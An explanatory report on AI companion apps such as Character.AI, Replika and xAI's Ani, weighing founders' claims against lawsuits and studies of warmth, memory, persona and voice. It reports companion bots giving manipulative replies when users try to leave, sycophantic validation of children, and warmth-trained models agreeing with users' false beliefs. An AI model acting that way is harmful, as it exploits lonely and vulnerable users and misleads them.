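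Shazeer made his best-known argument in September 2023, when Sarah Wang interviewed him for *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023). Explaining why he had started with friends rather than a more serious product, he said that entertainment is "imaginary friends that don't know you exist", and that there are billions of lonely people. He argued that an AI doctor would take longer to launch because it must not give false information, while a friend can launch quickly because it is just entertainment, and making things up is a feature. When Wang remarked that an AI friend faces a different standard from a self-driving car, he asked what standard people hold a comic book to.

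Shazeer is plainly right about storytelling. But an invented fact about someone's medication can do as much harm coming from a friend as from a doctor, and users who have a video game character as their therapist may well ask about theirs. Shazeer had described such users five months earlier. A comic book doesn't answer a teenager who asks whether to leave school, but his investors were advertising an AI that had. He built the product because billions of people are lonely, which is a poor reason to hold it to the standard of a comic book.

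Shazeer also admitted that the model could take in only a few thousand tokens (word fragments) at a time, so "your lifelong friend remembers what happened for the last half hour". Active users still spent about two hours a day on the app. People evidently didn't need long memory to keep talking, though it may improve a companion, as Cardinell says.

### From friends to fiction

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed a close relationship with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* calls it the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company. Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders. Google had rehired both men two months earlier in a $2.7 billion deal that licensed some of Character.AI's technology,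 Fortune (2025) reported.

In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) objected to humanlike design, to sycophancy that constantly validates children's emotions, and to a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Cardinell credits much the same features, apart from the sycophancy, with helping his users. In *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot*, the sociologist Sherry Turkle and the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn argued that a chatbot only performs emotion and cannot care for anyone, and that presuming otherwise can be dangerous.

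Character.AI first asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case on free speech grounds, Guo reported. Courts treated the chatbot as a product instead, according to Axios, and in January 2026 the company settled multiple lawsuits with families whose children had died by suicide or suffered other harm.

In December 2024, before Karandeep Anand arrived, the reporter Nitasha Tiku said in KCRW's *Some teens’ relationships with chatbots can spiral toward danger* that Character.AI was trying to reposition itself as an entertainment company. She said that companies in this industry alternate between marketing their apps for loneliness and for entertainment, and that their chief executives like to mention in interviews that people use the apps as a de facto therapist.

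Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, has mostly avoided arguing that support needs a personlike character. He told CNN in the summer of 2025 that he wanted people to create stories with characters instead of consuming "brain rot" on social media. He also wanted a less overbearing safety filter, since the existing one might censor a mention of blood in vampire fan fiction. That complaint is sensible if the product is fiction. But when he said in August 2025 that AI friends would not replace real ones, he still assumed that users have AI friends.

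That November, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18. Minors can still read and play through stories in the app, but only verified adults can talk to a character. The restriction also applies to Anand's daughter, who used to talk to a librarian character.

By 2026 Karan Anand had a new pitch for Character.AI. In The Media Brain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, he said it was becoming what you would get if the gaming platform Roblox, TikTok and the fan fiction site Wattpad "had a baby". He also said he fully supported the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would ban AI companions for all minors, and that Apple's and Google's app stores should be the first to check users' ages.

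Pennsylvania is suing the company, alleging that its chatbots unlawfully practise medicine. In a statement sent after the interview, the company said that its characters are fictional, that every chat carries a disclaimer that users should treat everything a character says as fiction, and that nobody should rely on the characters for professional advice.

The company now makes almost no public claim that its characters help people emotionally. But the disclaimer only tells users that what a character says isn't true, and untrue things can still console people, as novels do. An adult who talks to a kind character every night can get the same comfort whether the company calls the character a friend or a fiction, but calling it fiction means the company no longer has to show that the comfort is real or lasting.

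Character.AI's own rules suggest that it doesn't think of chat as ordinary fiction. It lets a fifteen-year-old read a story about a character but not talk to one. Characters in a chat answer the user, which Shazeer had seen as their advantage over television. Lawsuits may explain the age limit just as well. Still, Character.AI told eSafety that it had 37 trust and safety staff, and said that it directs users to help when they mention suicide, precautions that publishers of novels don't need to take.

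### Musk and the birth rate

xAI has offered the least argument for its companions. In August 2025 Elon Musk predicted that they would, against what most people would expect, raise the birth rate, and added that xAI would program them that way. He didn't explain how a companion would do this.

One possible mechanism is that a shy man might practise flirting with Ani, grow more confident, ask someone out, and eventually have a child he would not otherwise have had. Ani might also tell him to go out and meet people. Each step is possible, but he could stop at the first one, and the design gives him a reason to, because Ani's relationship levels reward time spent with Ani, not on dates.

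Psychiatric Times (2026) disagrees with Musk, describing xAI's characters as flirty, boundary-pushing and seemingly designed to substitute for human interaction. Neither prediction comes with data. xAI did not answer journalists who asked what safeguards the companions had. New York's coming rules for minors will remove most of Ani's features for sixteen-year-olds there.

Musk's prediction about the birth rate is hardly an argument about support. A companion could comfort thousands of lonely people without affecting how many children anyone has, or it could raise the birth rate by pressuring its users while making them miserable. National birth rates also change slowly and for many reasons, including housing costs and the age at which people marry, so even a rise in the next few years would be very weak evidence of Ani's effect. xAI could learn more by asking its users whether they have started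 dating since they began using Ani.

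## Do studies show that persona, memory and warmth cause the benefit?

The study Kuyda cites most is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a late-2021 survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. The researchers emailed a random selection of the app's users and gave each respondent a $20 gift card. On a standard scale, 90% of the respondents were lonely, compared with about 53% of American students in earlier research. About 63% described at least one good effect, and 30 people (3%) volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

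The survey had no control group, so nobody knows how similar students fared without the app. The one-month rule also left out people who had tried Replika and quit, including anyone it had upset. Even if Replika did prevent those suicide attempts, its persona may not be the reason, because features that don't require a persona could have helped. In 2021 the app used a library of 10,000 phrases that grew out of scripts by clinical psychologists, and it immediately referred users to a crisis line when they typed words connected with suicide.

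The thirty were more likely than other respondents to see Replika as human-like, which fits Kuyda's view. But people who think a chatbot saved their lives may come to see it that way afterwards. Maples and colleagues also warned of selection bias and wanted more research before anyone drew conclusions.

In 2025 Kuyda called this a study "we did with Harvard". All four authors were at Stanford, and a Stanford institute paid for the work, according to the paper's *Author Correction* (2024). Kuyda had said in 2024 that Replika was barely involved. She may have confused the study with research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, whose team got Replika's help reaching users for a different survey.

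### Feeling heard without believing in a person

De Freitas's group also ran some of the early experiments on companions. In the most relevant one, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), 1,381 people chatted for fifteen minutes with one of three bots, all running on GPT-4. One bot was a caring, friendly companion called Jessie. Another was a formal "AI assistant" that would help with any topic but had instructions not to give emotional responses. The third could only do arithmetic, unit conversions and grammar.

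On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with Jessie, by 2.1 after a chat with the assistant, and not at all after a chat with the arithmetic bot. Jessie's advantage over the assistant was 0.38 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to medium. Participants also rated how heard they felt, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". Jessie scored 71 and the assistant 25. In the statistical analysis, feeling heard explained more than twice as much of Jessie's advantage as the bot's conversational competence did.

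This is evidence for companions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the persona. The experiment in effect compares two of the four replies to the failed exam, the plain tool and the disclosed persona, and skips the warm assistant in between. Jessie had a name, a caring manner and a notice that "Jessie is writing", while the assistant in the experiment was deliberately cold, so warmth alone might have produced the whole difference.

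In an earlier experiment by the same team, some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others were told that the same chatbot was human. Only 37% of the second group believed this, and the researchers analysed just those 32 people. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, by 9.9 among those who believed the chatbot was human, and by 7.1 among people who chatted with a human stranger. The three-point gap is weak evidence that this belief helps, because the groups were small and excluding the sceptics undermined the random assignment. Still, people who knew they were talking to software felt less lonely afterwards, which supports Kuyda's statement that Replika doesn't need to pretend to be human.

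A user can feel heard by a chatbot while knowing that no person is listening. But the psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that chatbot conversations lack "that sense of being known by another person". If he is right, this may matter more over weeks than over fifteen minutes.

### What is left after a few weeks

De Freitas's team also followed people for a week. Loneliness dropped by about six points in a typical daily session, but it also declined over the week among people who only filled in the questionnaire. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) now describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief". His review does include a longer trial, which he co-wrote, where students who had a wellness-oriented companion for six weeks did better than students without it. But the comparison group had no app at all, so this trial doesn't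 show that the persona caused the benefit either.

Other trials have been less favorable to companions. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, they texted a random fellow student, chatted with an AI designed as an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The AI friend did no better than the journal. De Freitas objects that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions and that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand. That meeting might explain why texting a peer helped, but it wouldn't explain why the chatbot didn't help.

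In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 participants either use a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness or in relationships with other people. But participants who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on how they dealt with people. This fits Kuyda's view that Replika works only for people who want a relationship, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't vary how human the chatbot seemed. A wish for connection could have led participants both to see the chatbot as more human and to report larger effects.

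The trial that best tests the developers' claim varied how strongly a language model sought a relationship with the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) identified the pattern of internal activity in Meta's Llama 3.1 that goes with seeking a relationship. They added or subtracted that pattern to make five versions of the model. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and took a strong interest in the user. Each person in a representative sample of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

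People felt more understood by the relationship-seeking versions, by 10 points out of 100, and found them 7 points more engaging but no more helpful. Their mood after each chat was also slightly better, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end there was no difference in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval -0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which covers loneliness and social connectedness, was 0.04 standard deviations (-0.02 to 0.10). Even the top of that range is about a quarter of Jessie's advantage after fifteen minutes.

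The personlike manner made people more attached. They were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. Appeal and attachment both peaked when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking, so a developer who keeps adding personality may eventually put users off.

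A companion developer could fairly object that Kirk and colleagues recruited ordinary adults and assigned them an AI, whereas Replika's users sought one out, often because they were lonely. Half of the participants also talked about British politics instead of their own lives. But the participants who discussed personal and emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, which would be surprising if confiding in an AI caused the benefit.

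Evidence about people who chose their companions is harder to interpret. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard back from 439 about a year later. Users who kept up intense use, companionship or confiding tended to have lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with people in person. The associations were small. The researchers measured current use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people with nobody to see may simply chat more.

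AI in general, not just companion apps, may displace human company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers randomly assigned some of 625 active users of ChatGPT, which doesn't have much of a persona, to give up AI assistants for two weeks. These people became less lonely than the others and reported seeing more people in person.

### When Replika changed its characters

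On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. It gave the company twenty days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its global turnover. Replika strengthened its age checks. It also removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, worldwide without warning users. Characters that had flirted with users for months began answering "let's change the subject".

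According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), users wrote on Reddit that they felt rejected and heartbroken, and that their companions had been "lobotomized". Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24 the company let only people who had signed up before February 1 go back to the earlier version, which included erotic role-play.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Before the update, positive and negative posts were about equally common. Afterwards, users wrote about 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts. The researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had labelled sad, and in 40 of them the user was sad about having lost their Replika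 altogether. Reddit posters are probably more attached than the average user, and some were angry about money, since posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. But the update evidently hurt many people in a way that losing a spreadsheet feature would not.

The team then asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Their expected mourning was 51 on a 100-point scale if the companion turned cold and rejected them, compared with 8 if nothing changed. An option to restore the old companion lowered the 51 to 39. In another experiment, users expected to mourn a little even if the companion only got better at language, and much more if the upgrade let it be in love with 600 other users. These are predictions about imaginary updates, but they agree with what happened in 2023.

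Users also grieved when ChatGPT changed. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts by people protesting the loss of GPT-4o, many of whom wrote as if a friend had died. De Freitas's review reports that Replika users expressed loss more strongly, so a companion persona seems to deepen the grief.

All this supports Kuyda's point about continuity, but distress at losing something doesn't show that it was beneficial, since people also suffer when they give up cigarettes. That comparison is less unfair than it sounds, because participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became attached without any gain in health.

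Attachment also leaves users vulnerable to the company's decisions. A man whom Scientific American calls Mike lost his companion Anne when the app Soulmate closed in 2023, and told a researcher, "I hope she can come back." According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), no platform has deliberately designed a way for such relationships to end. Some apps make leaving harder. De Freitas describes an audit that found that when users tried to say goodbye, five companion apps gave manipulative replies such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" That line would make no sense coming from a tool, so this harm does depend on the personlike presentation.

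### What each feature has behind it

**Warmth** has the best evidence, at least for short-term relief. Jessie's caring manner is the most likely reason that people felt heard, and the relationship-seeking versions of Llama improved mood for a while. But training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to give warmer replies with the same content. The warmer models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user sounded sad. These models also agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Two models that the researchers made colder did about as well as the originals. The models tested date from 2024, and a careful developer may be able to avoid the problem, but the results support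 Cardinell's concern about sycophancy. The loss of accuracy was also greater for sad users, whom companion apps are meant to help.

**Memory** makes an AI feel more personal, but no trial in this report shows that it makes users healthier. Kirk and colleagues gave a random half of their participants a model that could draw on past chats. These participants rated their model's memory 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among those whose model had no memory. They saw the AI as slightly more of a friend, but memory had no effect on how much they liked it or on their emotional and social health. The relationship-seeking versions seemed more personalised even to people whose model remembered nothing.

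In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a stress chatbot that remembered data from users' wearable devices felt more personal than one that didn't, but users rated its recommendations about the same. Both groups wanted their chatbot to remember more of their conversations. Interviews with nineteen users of a companion in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) help explain why people want a chatbot to remember more. One user was surprised when the companion recalled "a small thing I'd mentioned only once". Another said that it remembered facts but did little with them.

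Almost no studies test whether a **persona**, apart from warmth, improves wellbeing. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism*, came close to separating the two in a study of 2,400 people in six countries. They varied whether a chatbot had a human name, a human emoji and a casual typing style, and separately whether it was warm and sociable. People wrote more to the chatbot with both sets of features, by 0.25 standard deviations, but they trusted it no more than the plainest version when deciding how many points to give it in a game. This is a problem for Kuyda's argument, which depends on users trusting the speaker, although a few minutes of chat about subjects such as food is very different from the relationship she has in mind. The effects also differed by country. Brazilians liked the humanlike chatbot more, while Japanese participants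 liked it less when it had the human name and casual style without the warmth.

A name by itself may have very little effect. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested a human name, a photo and a humanlike tone in an AI that helps people make decisions. Tone had the largest effect on how human the AI seemed, the photo had a small effect, and the name alone had none.

There is even less evidence that a **body** helps, and most of it concerns voice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice, and some talked to an expressive, emotionally engaging one. After adjusting for time spent, the voice users were slightly less lonely than the typists, by 0.04 points on a four-point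 scale with the neutral voice and 0.03 with the engaging one. The more humanlike voice therefore didn't visibly reduce loneliness more than the neutral one, though people used it longest. The benefits of voice faded among heavy users. They were lonelier and more dependent on the AI whichever version they had, perhaps because lonely people used it more. None of these experiments tested a lifelike 3D avatar like those Replika and xAI have built.
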